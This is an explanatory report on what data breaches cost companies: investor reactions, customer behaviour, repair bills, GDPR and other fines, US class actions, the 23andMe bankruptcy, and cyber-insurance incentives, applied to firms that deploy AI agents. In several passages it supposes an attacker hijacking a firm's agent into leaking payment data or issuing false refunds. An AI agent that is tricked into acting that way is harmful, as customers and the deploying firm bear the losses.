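A firm in the Gordon-Loeb model weighs security spending against expected losses in dollars, so a small percentage fall in a large company's value can justify a lot of spending. Firms in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample were worth $206bn on average and fell by an average of 0.15% on the day of the news, from which they calculate a loss of $309m. This figure is rough because it multiplies the average percentage fall by the average firm value. If smaller firms fall by a larger percentage, as Block found, the true average loss in dollars is lower.

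Kamiya and colleagues report a total loss of $104bn from 75 attacks, but this counts only attacks where the share price fell. Even firms that had never suffered a breach would show a large total loss if a researcher counted only the days their shares fell.

Even a loss of hundreds of millions doesn't show what fraction of the harm the firm bears. Some of the loss falls on other firms' shareholders. Kamiya and colleagues found that shares in the attacked firm's competitors fell by 0.37% over three days, perhaps because investors concluded that the whole industry was more exposed than they had thought.

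It is also unclear whether investors reward firms for taking care. In the same study, firms whose boards explicitly monitored risk lost about 4 percentage points less than others, which would give boards a reason to take visible precautions. But Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found larger falls at firms with better data-privacy policies, and suggested that investors felt let down.

### Whether managers feel it

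Shareholders lose money when the share price falls, but managers set the security budget. A chief executive who holds $30m of the firm's shares loses $300,000 when the price drops by 1%, and gets it back if the price recovers before they sell.

Kamiya and colleagues compared attacked firms that had lost financial information with similar firms, over the three years before and after the attack. On average, the chief executive's total pay didn't change significantly, but the bonus fell by 5 percentage points as a share of pay. Boards also replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which reward risk-taking less, and became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor firm-wide risk.

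Equifax's chief executive, Richard Smith, and other executives resigned after its breach, according to Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali. Cases this prominent might frighten managers at other firms into spending more on security than the average penalty would justify. But a few resignations don't show how much a breach raises the chance of dismissal, and managers at poorly performing firms may lose their jobs for other reasons.

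### What customers do

In September 2014, Home Depot, the largest home-improvement retailer in the United States, acknowledged that criminals had stolen the numbers of about 56 million payment cards. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether Home Depot's customers left, using one large bank's debit-card transactions for 302 stores over the 20 weeks from the end of June to mid-November.

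The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one, because simply comparing sales before and after the news would mix the effect of the breach with seasonal changes in spending. The breach affected every store, so they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with the 114 farther away. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.

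The estimated difference in sales was zero. It stayed close to zero when the researchers varied the three-mile limit from one to six miles, and when they looked separately at stores with high and low sales. Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs but did not mention losing customers.

The study is less conclusive than its title suggests. The margin of error on sales runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But Home Depot's stores sold about $80bn of goods a year, so even a 5% drop in sales across all of them would have meant about $850m in lost sales over the eleven weeks from disclosure. The design would also miss any loss that affected both groups of stores equally, such as from people everywhere putting off redecorating.

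The evidence from Target, a large US discount retailer, suggests the opposite. Hackers stole personal information about some 70 million of its customers in late 2013. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) report in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, an earlier version of their study, that Target's shares fell by 2.2% on the day of the announcement, a loss of $890m. *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, a summary of that work by NBER, a US economics institute, reports that Target's operating earnings fell by nearly 30%, or $1.58bn, over the following year, partly because of reduced customer traffic. Target directly linked only $292m of costs to the breach. However, the earnings figure comes from comparing one company before and after the breach, so it also includes the effects of anything else that went wrong that year.

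Kamiya and colleagues made a better comparison, using similar firms that were not attacked. Annual sales growth at attacked firms fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to those firms, mainly among large firms and retailers. The result barely reaches the weakest level of statistical significance they mark. Maréchal and colleagues cite a study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached firms lost sales.

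Customers can also keep buying from a breached company but change how they do it. Hydari and colleagues describe work by Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika on a retailer that had a breach in only one of its several sales channels. Affected customers spent less through that channel but moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded with time. The retailer therefore lost less than a study of the breached channel alone would suggest.

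Company accounts show a similar difference between upsetting customers and being unable to serve them. Mutallimov and colleagues matched US listed firms hit by 338 incidents with similar firms that had none. After data breaches, firms borrowed and invested more but had no lasting fall in operating profit. After ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's systems and demand payment, earnings fell, and revenue was about 13% lower than expected a year later. The revenue figure comes from only 58 observations, but a firm would plausibly lose more sales when it cannot take orders than when it leaks its customers' data.

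### When customers can leave

Customers can punish a careless firm only if they hear about the breach, have an alternative, and believe the alternative is safer. Home Depot's customers had heard about the breach, and many had a Lowe's nearby, but they had little reason to think Lowe's protected cards any better. Hydari and colleagues add that a single breach barely changes a customer's estimate of the risk of another. Cardholders may also expect the bank to refund fraudulent charges, which would give them less reason to care which shop leaks their number.

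Customers find it harder to leave a breached company when leaving means moving a bank account, changing doctors or replacing software that a whole business uses. Some of the people harmed are not customers. Equifax collects records on people who never chose to deal with it, and they can't take their records elsewhere. Its share price still fell sharply after its breach, so investors must have feared something other than a consumer boycott, such as lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of the businesses that buy its reports.

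Business customers are probably the most able to respond. They can ask about security before they sign a contract, and a single large client may bring in enough revenue that losing it would hurt the company.

### What a deployer of agents could expect

Nobody has yet measured how investors or customers respond to a series of hijacked agents, so any estimate has to come from older kinds of breach.

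Suppose a listed retailer worth $50bn gives an agent access to its customers' payment details, and someone hijacks the agent and steals them. If investors react as they did to the thefts of financial data that Kamiya and colleagues studied, the retailer loses about 1.1% of its value, or $550m. If such a theft has a 1% chance of happening each year, and tighter permissions would halve that chance, the permissions are worth about $2.75m a year to shareholders. That would justify a good deal of engineering and some lost convenience. But if the true average effect is close to zero, which the corrected t-statistics do not rule out, investors provide almost no incentive to tighten permissions.

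A listed firm worth $500m whose agent holds as many payment details would lose only $5.5m at the same percentage, although outsiders would suffer the same harm. The same permissions would be worth $27,500 a year to its shareholders, less than an engineer's salary. If small firms lose 7.5%, as Block's figures suggest, the permissions would be worth about $190,000 a year.

Investors would never hear about many hijackings. If an attacker tricked an agent into sending $200,000 in false refunds, a large retailer would probably treat it as ordinary fraud, with no effect on the share price. The retailer would still bear that loss directly. The share price matters more when the agent leaks other people's data or stops the business from running. The first few serious hijackings might also draw unusual attention, since Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell more after a firm's first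 attack than after later ones. But Kamiya and colleagues found larger falls when a firm suffered a second attack within a year.

An unlisted firm such as the furniture shop has no share price, so the market pressure on it to secure its agent comes almost entirely from customers. Most of them rarely buy furniture. If the agent leaks their addresses and correspondence, some will be angry, but many wouldn't have bought again soon anyway, and new customers may never hear about the breach. However, the owner personally bears the whole private loss, unlike a salaried chief executive.

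Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali repeat an estimate from the National Cybersecurity Alliance that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. Owners would have a very strong reason to prevent an attack if it caused most small firms to close, but the figure alone doesn't show how many would have closed anyway. Event studies can't measure the effect because these firms have no traded shares.

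Customers are likely to put much stronger pressure on an unlisted firm that runs agents for other businesses. If the firm has ten clients that pay it equal amounts and one cancels after an agent is hijacked, it loses a tenth of its revenue.

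## Repair bills, fines and lawsuits

After a breach, even a privately held firm has to pay investigators and lawyers, and occasionally a regulator or its customers. Most breaches cost between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand dollars in total. Fines are rare, and successful lawsuits often pay only a few dollars per person affected. The worst breaches cost more than $1bn, which raises the average loss to many times the typical loss.

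### The typical loss and the average loss

The best-known estimates come from *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016) by Sasha Romanosky of RAND, a US research institute. He studied about 12,000 incidents that Advisen, which sells loss data to insurers, had collected from public sources. According to *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the 602 data breaches with a known cost had a mean cost of $5.87m, a median of $170,000 and a maximum of $572m. One in five cost more than $1m.

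Across all types of cyber incident, the typical cost was about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent each year on information security, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). Most incidents cost the firm less than 0.4% of its annual revenue.

These figures have serious gaps. Only 921 of the 12,000 incidents, or 7.6%, had a recorded cost, usually because the firm disclosed it or somebody filed a claim. Large breaches attract more attention, so the typical breach probably costs less than the sample suggests. But the recorded costs generally leave out lost sales, reputational damage and all harm to customers, and they can miss bills that arrive late. For example, CISA reports that the recorded loss for the US government's personnel office omitted about $756m in contracts for long-term credit monitoring. Including those contracts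 would more than triple the average for all 103 government incidents in the data.

A risk-neutral firm should base its budget on the mean, but the mean in Romanosky's data reflects disasters at very large companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 103 largest incidents Cyentia, a research firm, had found since 2015 had a median cost of $47m, and that five cost more than $1bn. Equifax was one of the five. The furniture shop could never lose that much, so it should use the mean for firms its size.

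### Newer figures, by size of firm

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* comes closer to this. It covers 38,181 US insurance claims with recorded losses, for incidents from 2019 to October 2025, and adds back the deductible each firm paid. Half the incidents cost more than $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000, and 2.5% more than $5m.

The median incident cost $38,000 at firms with revenue below $25m and $283,000 at those above $250m, where the costliest 2.5% of incidents cost more than $22m each. Small firms lose less money but a larger share of their revenue. In their costliest 2.5% of cases, they lost over 7% of a year's revenue, while larger firms lost less than 2% even in extreme cases. At 7%, a furniture shop with sales of $2m would lose $140,000, which could easily exceed its annual profit.

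The data include only insured firms and only the losses their policies covered, so Verizon treats the figures as a lower bound. Verizon also excludes claims that paid nothing, many of them for losses smaller than the deductible, which raises the median.

Losses have grown since Romanosky's study. The median loss in the insurance claims rose by 80%, from about $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, while consumer prices rose by 23%. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which uses a later edition of the data Romanosky studied, reports that costs have risen eightfold as a share of revenue and extreme losses have risen fivefold to $32m. Romanosky's figure of 0.4% is therefore probably out of date, although Cyentia also found that losses among retailers had fallen sharply.

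The toy company Hasbro detected an intruder in its network in late March 2026, and the disruption lasted through the second quarter. The company had direct expenses of $11m, lost about $25m in revenue for the quarter and expected to spend roughly $20m more on remediation, according to Webull's *Marvel Super Heroes Help Hasbro Unlock Magic's Biggest Quarter Ever* (2026). It had not recognised any insurance payments by the end of June (Hasbro, 2026). The actual and expected expenses total about $31m, less than 1% of Hasbro's annual revenue of more than $4bn. The lost revenue overstates the lost profit, because Hasbro saves the cost of making whatever it doesn't sell.

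Invoice-redirection fraud is the closest parallel to a hijacked agent that can make payments. An attacker takes over or imitates a supplier's email account and persuades the victim to pay the supplier's bills into a new bank account. Verizon puts the median cost at around $55,000, with an occasional loss of $10m. The deceived firm bears most of the loss unless the police or its bank recover the money.

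### Why survey figures run to millions

Security companies often quote average costs of several million dollars per breach. Many of these figures come from the Ponemon Institute. IBM, which sells security services, has long sponsored the institute's annual survey. Carrier Management (2016) reported that Ponemon surveyed 314 companies in ten countries in 2014 and calculated an average of $3.5m per breach.

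Much of the contrast with Romanosky's $200,000 arises because that figure is a median and Ponemon's is a mean. Ponemon's sample also leans towards larger companies. Its US average for 2017 was $7.35m, or $3.32m without opportunity costs such as lost customers and damaged goodwill. The smaller figure is below Romanosky's mean of $5.87m, partly because Ponemon excludes the largest breaches. Even the insurance claims would average at least $1m, but Verizon chooses not to publish that average because it thinks it misrepresents the usual loss.

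Lost customers are a real private loss, so Ponemon is right to count them if the aim is to measure a firm's incentive. But a company's staff have to estimate how many customers would otherwise have stayed, which even the Home Depot study could not measure precisely with bank data. The more such items a study includes, the higher and less certain its total becomes. Deloitte, a consulting firm, reached $150m by adding costs like loss of brand value and higher insurance premiums, according to eWeek. CISA warns that sellers of security products tend to overstate how severe and likely the damage is.

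### Whether modest spending is rational

Romanosky concluded that cyber risks often matter less to companies than people think. He told RAND that companies "operate in ways that minimize their costs", and he did not blame them for it. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), writing that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

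As a rough check, the Gordon-Loeb model's 37% ceiling implies that a firm should spend $200,000 a year only if it would otherwise expect to lose at least $540,000 a year. If each incident costs $200,000, the firm would have to expect almost three a year without that spending. If each costs the mean of $5.87m, about a 9% yearly chance of an incident is enough. The typical budget is thus reasonable if firms would otherwise face frequent attacks or a small chance of a very costly one. Firms might even be spending too much relative to their own losses, though these figures leave out losses to others.

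### Fines: how likely and how large

A firm's expected loss from fines depends on their probability as well as their size, and the probability seems low. CISA reports on 2,003 insurance claims by small and medium-sized US firms, nine of which included a regulatory fine. The median fine was $14,000 and the largest was $60,000. In Verizon's much larger set, fewer than 50 claims involved any penalty or fine. Both counts understate how often firms are fined, since many policies exclude fines and regulators can take years to impose them, but even ten times as many would be a small fraction of the claims.

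European regulators can impose much larger fines. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, the maximum for serious violations is €20m or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In the year to January 2026, regulators received an average of 443 breach notifications a day and imposed about €1.2bn in fines, or roughly €7,400 per notification, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). However, €530m of that total was a single fine on a social media company for sending personal data to China, not for a breach. Without it, the average is about €4,100, and some of the remaining fines were also for other violations. The record GDPR fine, €1.2bn against Meta in 2023, was for data transfers too.

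Most notified breaches are minor, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, so a firm that loses millions of records faces a much higher chance of a fine than these averages imply. Fines also vary widely in size. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, examined 25 fines on listed companies or their subsidiaries in 2019. The average was nearly €17m, or about 0.15% of the parent company's revenue, but the median company was fined about €80,000. Two British cases made up three-quarters of the total.

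In those two cases, Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced in July 2019 that it intended to fine British Airways about £183m and the hotel group Marriott £99.2m after hackers stole customers' data. In October 2020, it fined them £20m and £18.4m. The regulator made these reductions before any appeal, after the companies had put their case to it, and its penalty notices attributed only £4m of each reduction to the pandemic. A German court cut another fine in the sample, on the internet company United Internet, from €9.55m to €900,000. Google's appeal against a €50m fine failed. According to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*, all GDPR fines in Britain added up to about £65m by early 2026, little more than a third of what the regulator had first proposed for British Airways alone.

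Suppose an airline has a 5% chance each year of a serious breach, and a one-in-ten chance of being fined if a breach happens. A £183m fine would add £915,000 a year to its expected loss, while a £20m fine would add only £100,000. The airline would also pay the fine about two years after the breach, when it might have different managers.

South Korea has acted faster. Its privacy regulator fined the mobile operator SK Telecom 134.8bn won (about $97m) in August 2025, about four months after the company discovered that hackers had stolen the data of some 23 million subscribers. The fine was a record at the time but came to only about $4 per subscriber, or roughly 1% of the company's revenue. In 2026 South Korea's legislature raised the maximum fine for the most serious cases from 3% of revenue to 10%. A higher maximum raises the expected fine only if regulators were already imposing fines near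 the old one or increase their usual fines along with it.

Even a small expected fine can matter if it depends on how careful the firm was. For example, a firm that neglects security might have a 10% yearly chance of a breach and, if breached, a one-in-five chance of a $5m fine. It would expect to pay $100,000 a year in fines. A careful firm might have a 5% chance of a breach and, because the regulator finds little to criticise, a one-in-fifty chance of the same fine. It would expect to pay $5,000, so taking care would save $95,000 a year. If the regulator fined one in five breached firms regardless of care, taking care would save only $50,000.

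### How investors react to a fine

Ford and colleagues also measured how share prices moved when regulators announced the 25 fines. From the announcement day through the third trading day after it, the average cumulative abnormal return was −0.96% (t-statistic −3.2), and returns were negative for 19 of the 25 fines. They concluded that the loss in market value almost always far exceeded the fine and was on average nearly 29,000 times as large.

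That multiple is an average of ratios, and a few tiny fines dominate it. The bank BNP Paribas was fined €2,000, and its shares fell by 1.5% against the market, which the study counts as a loss of €935m. A large bank's shares often move that much in four days for other reasons. Dividing the average market loss by the average fine gives a multiple of about 70. Even then, the losses are overstated for some companies, because the study applied price changes from 2019 to company values from February 2021, when Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth far more.

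The fall of almost 1% is also less reliable than its t-statistic suggests. The researchers tested ten periods and based their further analysis on the one with the largest fall. None of the periods that began before the announcement showed a significant effect, and after ten trading days the average return was slightly positive. Fifteen of the fines, most of them small, came from Spain and Romania, and several were against companies in the same industry, so the results may not be independent. Some of the fines, including Google's, concerned consent or other privacy rules rather than a breach.

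*The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2021), a companion study, found no significant overall fall in share prices after 44 breach announcements from 2017 to 2019. The study left out Travelex, a currency-exchange company whose parent's shares fell by 75% in three days and which later went into administration, a form of insolvency. The finding makes a large effect from fines harder to believe, since it would be odd if investors ignored most breaches but cut a company's value by hundreds of millions over a fine of a few thousand euros. This evidence doesn't justify budgeting for a second fall of 1% when the fine arrives.

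### What US courts count as an injury

In the United States, affected customers can sue as a group in a class action. To sue in federal court, they need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Standing is difficult to establish after a data breach because a stolen Social Security number may lie unused for years, and a victim of identity theft may not know which of several breaches was responsible.

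The Supreme Court tightened the requirement in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the court allowed only those 1,853 to claim damages. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files, and the risk that a lender might one day see them was not enough by itself to support a claim for damages.

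By the same reasoning, people whose stolen data nobody has misused may have no claim for damages. Lower courts have not applied this reasoning uniformly. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), a federal appeals court allowed a plaintiff to sue even though she knew of no misuse of her own data, because thieves had taken it deliberately, they had apparently misused another customer's data, and she had spent time protecting herself as a result of the theft. Plaintiffs can also turn to state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rule.

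European law recognises more kinds of injury but does not offer more generous compensation. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that fear or annoyance can justify compensation under the GDPR if the claimant proves it. But Ireland's Supreme Court described the scope for significant awards as "very, very modest", DLA Piper reports.

### What settlements pay, and to whom

Uncertainty about standing gives both sides a reason to settle, since the company avoids a small risk of an enormous judgment and the plaintiffs avoid a larger risk of getting nothing. In Verizon's data, only 6.4% of claims included any liability loss. Retailers had the highest rate, about 18%. These shares may rise, because lawsuits over recent breaches are still under way. The median liability loss was about $22,000, while the costliest 2.5% came to more than $4.1m.

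In 2019 Equifax agreed to one of the largest breach settlements, at least $575m, after the data of about 147 million people was exposed. Of this, $175m went to states and territories, $100m to the federal consumer-finance regulator, and at least $300m to a fund for consumers. The fund could grow to $425m, or about $2.90 per person affected. T-Mobile's 2022 settlement of $350m, for about 77 million people, comes to $4.60 per person.

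Most people never file a claim, so those who do can receive more than the average, but they can also receive much less than they expect. Equifax's settlement offered $125 to people who already had credit monitoring, but initially set aside $31m for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. It also valued time spent dealing with the breach at $25 an hour. If one in ten affected people had lost an hour, their time would have been worth about $370m, close to the maximum size of the whole consumer fund.

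The court awarded the consumers' lawyers $77.5m, about 20% of the $380.5m then set aside for the class action. These fees reduce what victims receive without changing what the company pays, so they don't weaken its incentive to prevent a breach. They may strengthen it, because nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $2.90, and lawyers bring such cases for the prospect of a large fee.

### When the firm cannot pay

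The genetic-testing company 23andMe announced in October 2023 that attackers had obtained data on 6.9 million customers. The attackers had used credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from other websites. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) reports in *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* that the states' investigators found the company had not required a second proof of identity at login, compared passwords with lists of stolen ones, or dealt properly with unusual login patterns such as a massive spike in attempts. The company learned of the breach months after the data became public. The missing protections are standard and fairly cheap, though a second login step inconveniences customers.

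23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It cited the breach and the resulting lawsuits, but also growing competition and falling demand for its tests, according to *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (Stempel, 2026). A nonprofit controlled by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought its assets for $305m. The bankruptcy court approved $46.75m for affected customers. That is about $6.80 for each of the 6.9 million, although the fund covers only those in the United States, and not all of them.

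A coalition of 42 attorneys general settled the states' claims in July 2026. The settlement recognised $150m in claims, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). The states will receive $18m, or 12 cents on the dollar, because the estate has limited funds and many other creditors. Minnesota's share is about $5.60 per affected resident.

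In May 2026 California sued 23andMe, by then renamed Chrome Holding, in state court over the data of 855,541 Californians, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026). On 10 July the bankruptcy judge ruled that the company's reorganisation plan barred the state from seeking money, though it could still seek other remedies. California had argued that this would make bankruptcy courts "a haven for wrongdoers". The judge disagreed and said the state had taken part in the bankruptcy case and had a chance to object there, Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) reports.

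California law also lets residents claim between about $100 and $800 each for certain breaches without proving a financial loss. The minimum award for every affected Californian would have totalled about $86m, nearly twice what all the company's customers are to receive. Such rights do little for victims once the claims exceed what the firm has.

Bankruptcy still gives a firm some reason to prevent a breach, because shareholders can lose their whole investment. Once they have lost it, a larger penalty takes money from the other creditors, who had no control over the company's passwords. Besides cash, the states obtained sale terms that require the buyer to improve data security, analyse its risks and let customers delete their data. These terms protect customers in future, but they cost the former shareholders money only if they lowered the price the buyer would pay.

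### Where the money goes

A given expense from a breach gives a firm the same incentive to invest in security whether the money goes to a consultant, a government or a customer. But a fine, unlike compensation, does not reduce the losses of the people harmed.

The typical amounts below are medians from Verizon's claims, except those for notices and fines, which come from the small-firm claims that CISA reports. Each amount covers only the cases where that payment was made, so the rows don't add up to the cost of one breach.

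| Cost to the firm | Who receives the money | Share of claims | Typical amount | Extreme amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | Security firms, lawyers, software suppliers | Almost 70% | $25,000 | About $31m, spent and expected (Hasbro) |
| Notices and credit monitoring | Mailing and monitoring companies, for the benefit of people affected | About 17% for notices | $8,000 for notices | About $756m for monitoring (US personnel office) |
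| Stolen money and ransoms | Criminals | About 25% | $50,000 for redirected invoices | About $10m for redirected invoices |
| Interrupted business | Nobody, or competitors that gain the sales | About 10% | $90,000 | Almost $5m in the costliest 2.5% |
| Fines and payments to regulators | Governments | Under 1% | $14,000 | $275m (Equifax) |
| Settlements and other liability | People affected and their lawyers, sometimes card companies | 6.4% | $22,000 | Up to $425m (Equifax) |

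## What cyber-insurance does to the incentive

A firm can pass many of these bills to an insurer for a fixed annual payment. A breach then costs the firm less, which gives it less reason to prevent one. The insurer can counter this by charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them. Many insurers did little of either until ransomware losses mounted in 2020 and 2021. Nearly all of them then began to require a second proof of identity at login. Most policies today have no wording on AI, so a deployer often can't tell whether its insurer would pay for damage done by a hijacked agent.

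### How a policy changes the calculation

The firm pays an annual premium. When it makes a claim, it pays the first part of the loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Exclusions list the losses the insurer won't pay for, and conditions list the protections the firm must have. These terms determine how much moral hazard a policy creates, which is how much less care the firm takes because the insurer will pay for the loss.

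The retailer in the Gordon-Loeb example stands to lose $5m in a successful attack, so it spends $216,000 on security and cuts the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 6.3%. Suppose it buys a policy that pays everything above a $500,000 deductible. The insurer assumes the retailer will stay as careful as before and charges $285,000, which is 6.3% of $4.5m. With the premium fixed, a successful attack costs the retailer only $500,000, which in this model is too little to justify any security spending.

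The insurer can prevent this if it can observe the retailer's security and set the premium to match. The retailer then bears the full $5m again, $500,000 directly and the rest through a premium that rises with the risk, so it goes back to spending $216,000 on security.

The insurer could also refuse cover unless the retailer buys protections that cost $300,000 and cut the attacker's chance of success to 5%. On average, the retailer would pay $18,000 a year more than it would without insurance. It would probably accept if it couldn't survive a $5m loss or if its clients insisted on insurance, and it would then be safer than without it.

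| | Security spending | Attacker's chance | Premium | Retailer's average yearly cost | Outsiders' average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $216,000 | 6.3% | None | $532,000 | $2.8m |
| Fixed premium, no questions asked | $0 | 20% | $285,000 | $385,000 | $9.0m |
| Premium that follows the risk | $216,000 | 6.3% | $285,000 | $532,000 | $2.8m |
| Cover only with $300,000 of protections | $300,000 | 5% | $225,000 | $550,000 | $2.3m |

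*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) argues that insurance raises security spending when insurers can observe security perfectly. In this example, however, an accurate premium only removes the moral hazard that the insurance created, which leaves spending at $216,000. Spending rises above that if the insurer adds a profit margin proportional to the risk. With a 40% margin, the retailer acts as though an attack would cost it $6.8m and spends $269,000.

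*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that insurance can do more for firms with limited assets. With full insurance at a premium that matched its risk, a retailer with only $2m to lose would spend $216,000 on security instead of $100,000. But its average yearly cost would rise from $300,000 to $532,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the policy unless a law or a client requires it. Trout, who works for an insurer of AI risks, favours making insurance mandatory for the companies that develop the most advanced models.

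Insurers have an interest in reducing third parties' losses only when the policyholder is liable for them. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, makes the broader claim that insurers have an interest in reducing all of a policyholder's losses, including damages suffered by third parties. In the example, outsiders lose $45m that neither the retailer nor its insurer has to pay, so the insurer has no reason of its own to demand the $900,000 of security that would minimise the total cost to everyone.

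### How insurers priced security

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined what US policies covered and how insurers set prices. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes the summary from an earlier version, which reported that many insurers charged a flat rate based on the expected loss. Others adjusted the rate for the firm's size and industry, or for the deductible and limit. Only the more sophisticated policies took account of the protections that applicants listed in a questionnaire. A flat rate is close to the second row of the table, although a large deductible or a low limit would leave the firm with more of the loss.

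Competition helps to explain why insurers didn't ask for more. Woods writes in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for the market's first two decades, applicants and brokers looked for the insurer with the lowest price and the lowest standards. This kept better-informed insurers from using what they knew. The retailer in the example would also choose the laxer insurer, because its total yearly cost would be $385,000 with the insurer that asks no questions and $550,000 with the one that requires protections. The lax insurer pays out $900,000 a year on average for a premium of $285,000. But the retailer suffers no successful attack in four years out of five, so an insurer with few such clients could take a while to notice its mistake.

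Insurers call a market soft when they compete for customers with low prices and easy terms, and hard when they raise prices and turn applicants away. Ransomware made the cyber market hard. Woods writes that this created an opportunity for insurers who could price risk accurately and push policyholders towards better security.

The best-known result was a requirement for multi-factor authentication, where users give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The broker Risk Placement Services estimated that nearly all cyber insurers had added the requirement within a year, as ransomware claims soared, according to Insurance Insider US's *RPS*. Corvus Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Broker Tips* told brokers that insurers would typically expect it for remote access, email and administrators' accounts. A firm could no longer avoid the requirement by switching insurers, and would have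 to give up cover or answer the questionnaire untruthfully.

Insurers could weaken their security requirements if the market softens again and they compete harder for customers. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, also identify market dynamics that limit how much insurers can improve security. Multi-factor authentication might remain a requirement because it is cheap and familiar. A competing insurer would find it easier to drop a new requirement that makes agents less useful.

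### Whether the protections worked, and whether insurers caused them

A protection can reduce claims even if insurers had nothing to do with its adoption, and insurers can make firms adopt protections that don't help.

The Geneva Association cites a study in which firms that regularly tested their incident response plans were significantly less likely to make breach-related claims. It also cites an analysis by the insurer Allianz, in which policyholders' own decisions significantly influenced the size of more than 80% of large claims. Basic measures could have prevented many of those incidents. Both findings are plausible, but firms that test their plans are probably careful in other ways too, so the first finding doesn't show how much the testing helped.

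Requiring a protection also doesn't guarantee that it keeps intruders out. The insurer Coalition found that 45% of ransomware claims in 2024 began with access through a virtual private network, which employees use to connect from outside the office, and 18% through remote desktop software. Multi-factor authentication should protect both kinds of access, but some intruders exploit software flaws instead of logging in, and some firms probably protect only part of their systems.

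The evidence that insurers caused adoption comes mostly from surveys. About 96% of companies surveyed by Delinea, a security vendor, said they had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved their cover. Sophos, another vendor, found that 76% had increased their security investment to apply for cover. Vendors benefit from these findings, and a company that had already planned the purchase could truthfully give the same answer. Ransomware also frightened firms that had no insurance, and some firms faced legal requirements at about the same time.

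Insurers do refuse or limit cover because of weak security. Allianz refused to cover an airport partly because it lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access. The Geneva Association describes a veterinary medicine company with weak security that could get only limited cover until it improved its controls. These cases show that insurers can influence security, but insurers choose which cases to publicise. A better test would compare adoption of multi-factor authentication at insured and uninsured firms before and after insurers required it, and none of these surveys does so. Still, it seems likely that insurers at least hastened its spread, because nearly all of them began demanding it within a short period and losing cover would have cost many firms more than complying.

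Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen ran the most direct test of moral hazard among the studies the Geneva Association reviews. Ning used 2019 to 2022 data on cyber policies, incidents and security scores from one of the largest US insurance brokers. Riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance, but Ning found no evidence that buying it made them less secure, whether measured by outside security scores or later incidents.

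That weakens the simple claim that insured firms stop caring about security. However, the period includes the hard market, when moral hazard should be smallest because insurers were strictest. Firms that buy a policy may also postpone new protections rather than cut spending on existing ones, which would take longer to show up in the data.

The same study found little sign that insurers charged firms with good security less. Firms' external security scores didn't meaningfully affect their premiums. Insurers relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and controlled their exposure mostly by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large firms. The Geneva Association adds that even when there is a discount, it can be too small to matter, since a firm won't spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that would pay at most $100,000.

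Agents make it harder for insurers to observe a firm's security. An insurer can scan a firm's website from outside and see an outdated server, but it can't see whether a refund agent is also allowed to change customers' bank details. It has to ask the firm, which may not know. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that CyberCube, a risk-modelling company, sees insurers starting to look at whether agents have least-privilege access and whether safeguards apply before an agent acts. These are the right questions for the furniture shop. But the Geneva Association found that some firms resist protections that disrupt daily work, as narrow permissions do.

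### Losses that stay with the firm

Insurance rarely covers a firm's whole loss. From 2020 to 2024, average payouts to small and medium-sized firms in the United States, Canada and Britain were almost 70% of the average cost of an incident, according to NetDiligence data reproduced by the Geneva Association. Insured firms therefore bore about 30% of the cost themselves, plus any loss of customers that the data left out, while firms without cyber-insurance bore all of it.

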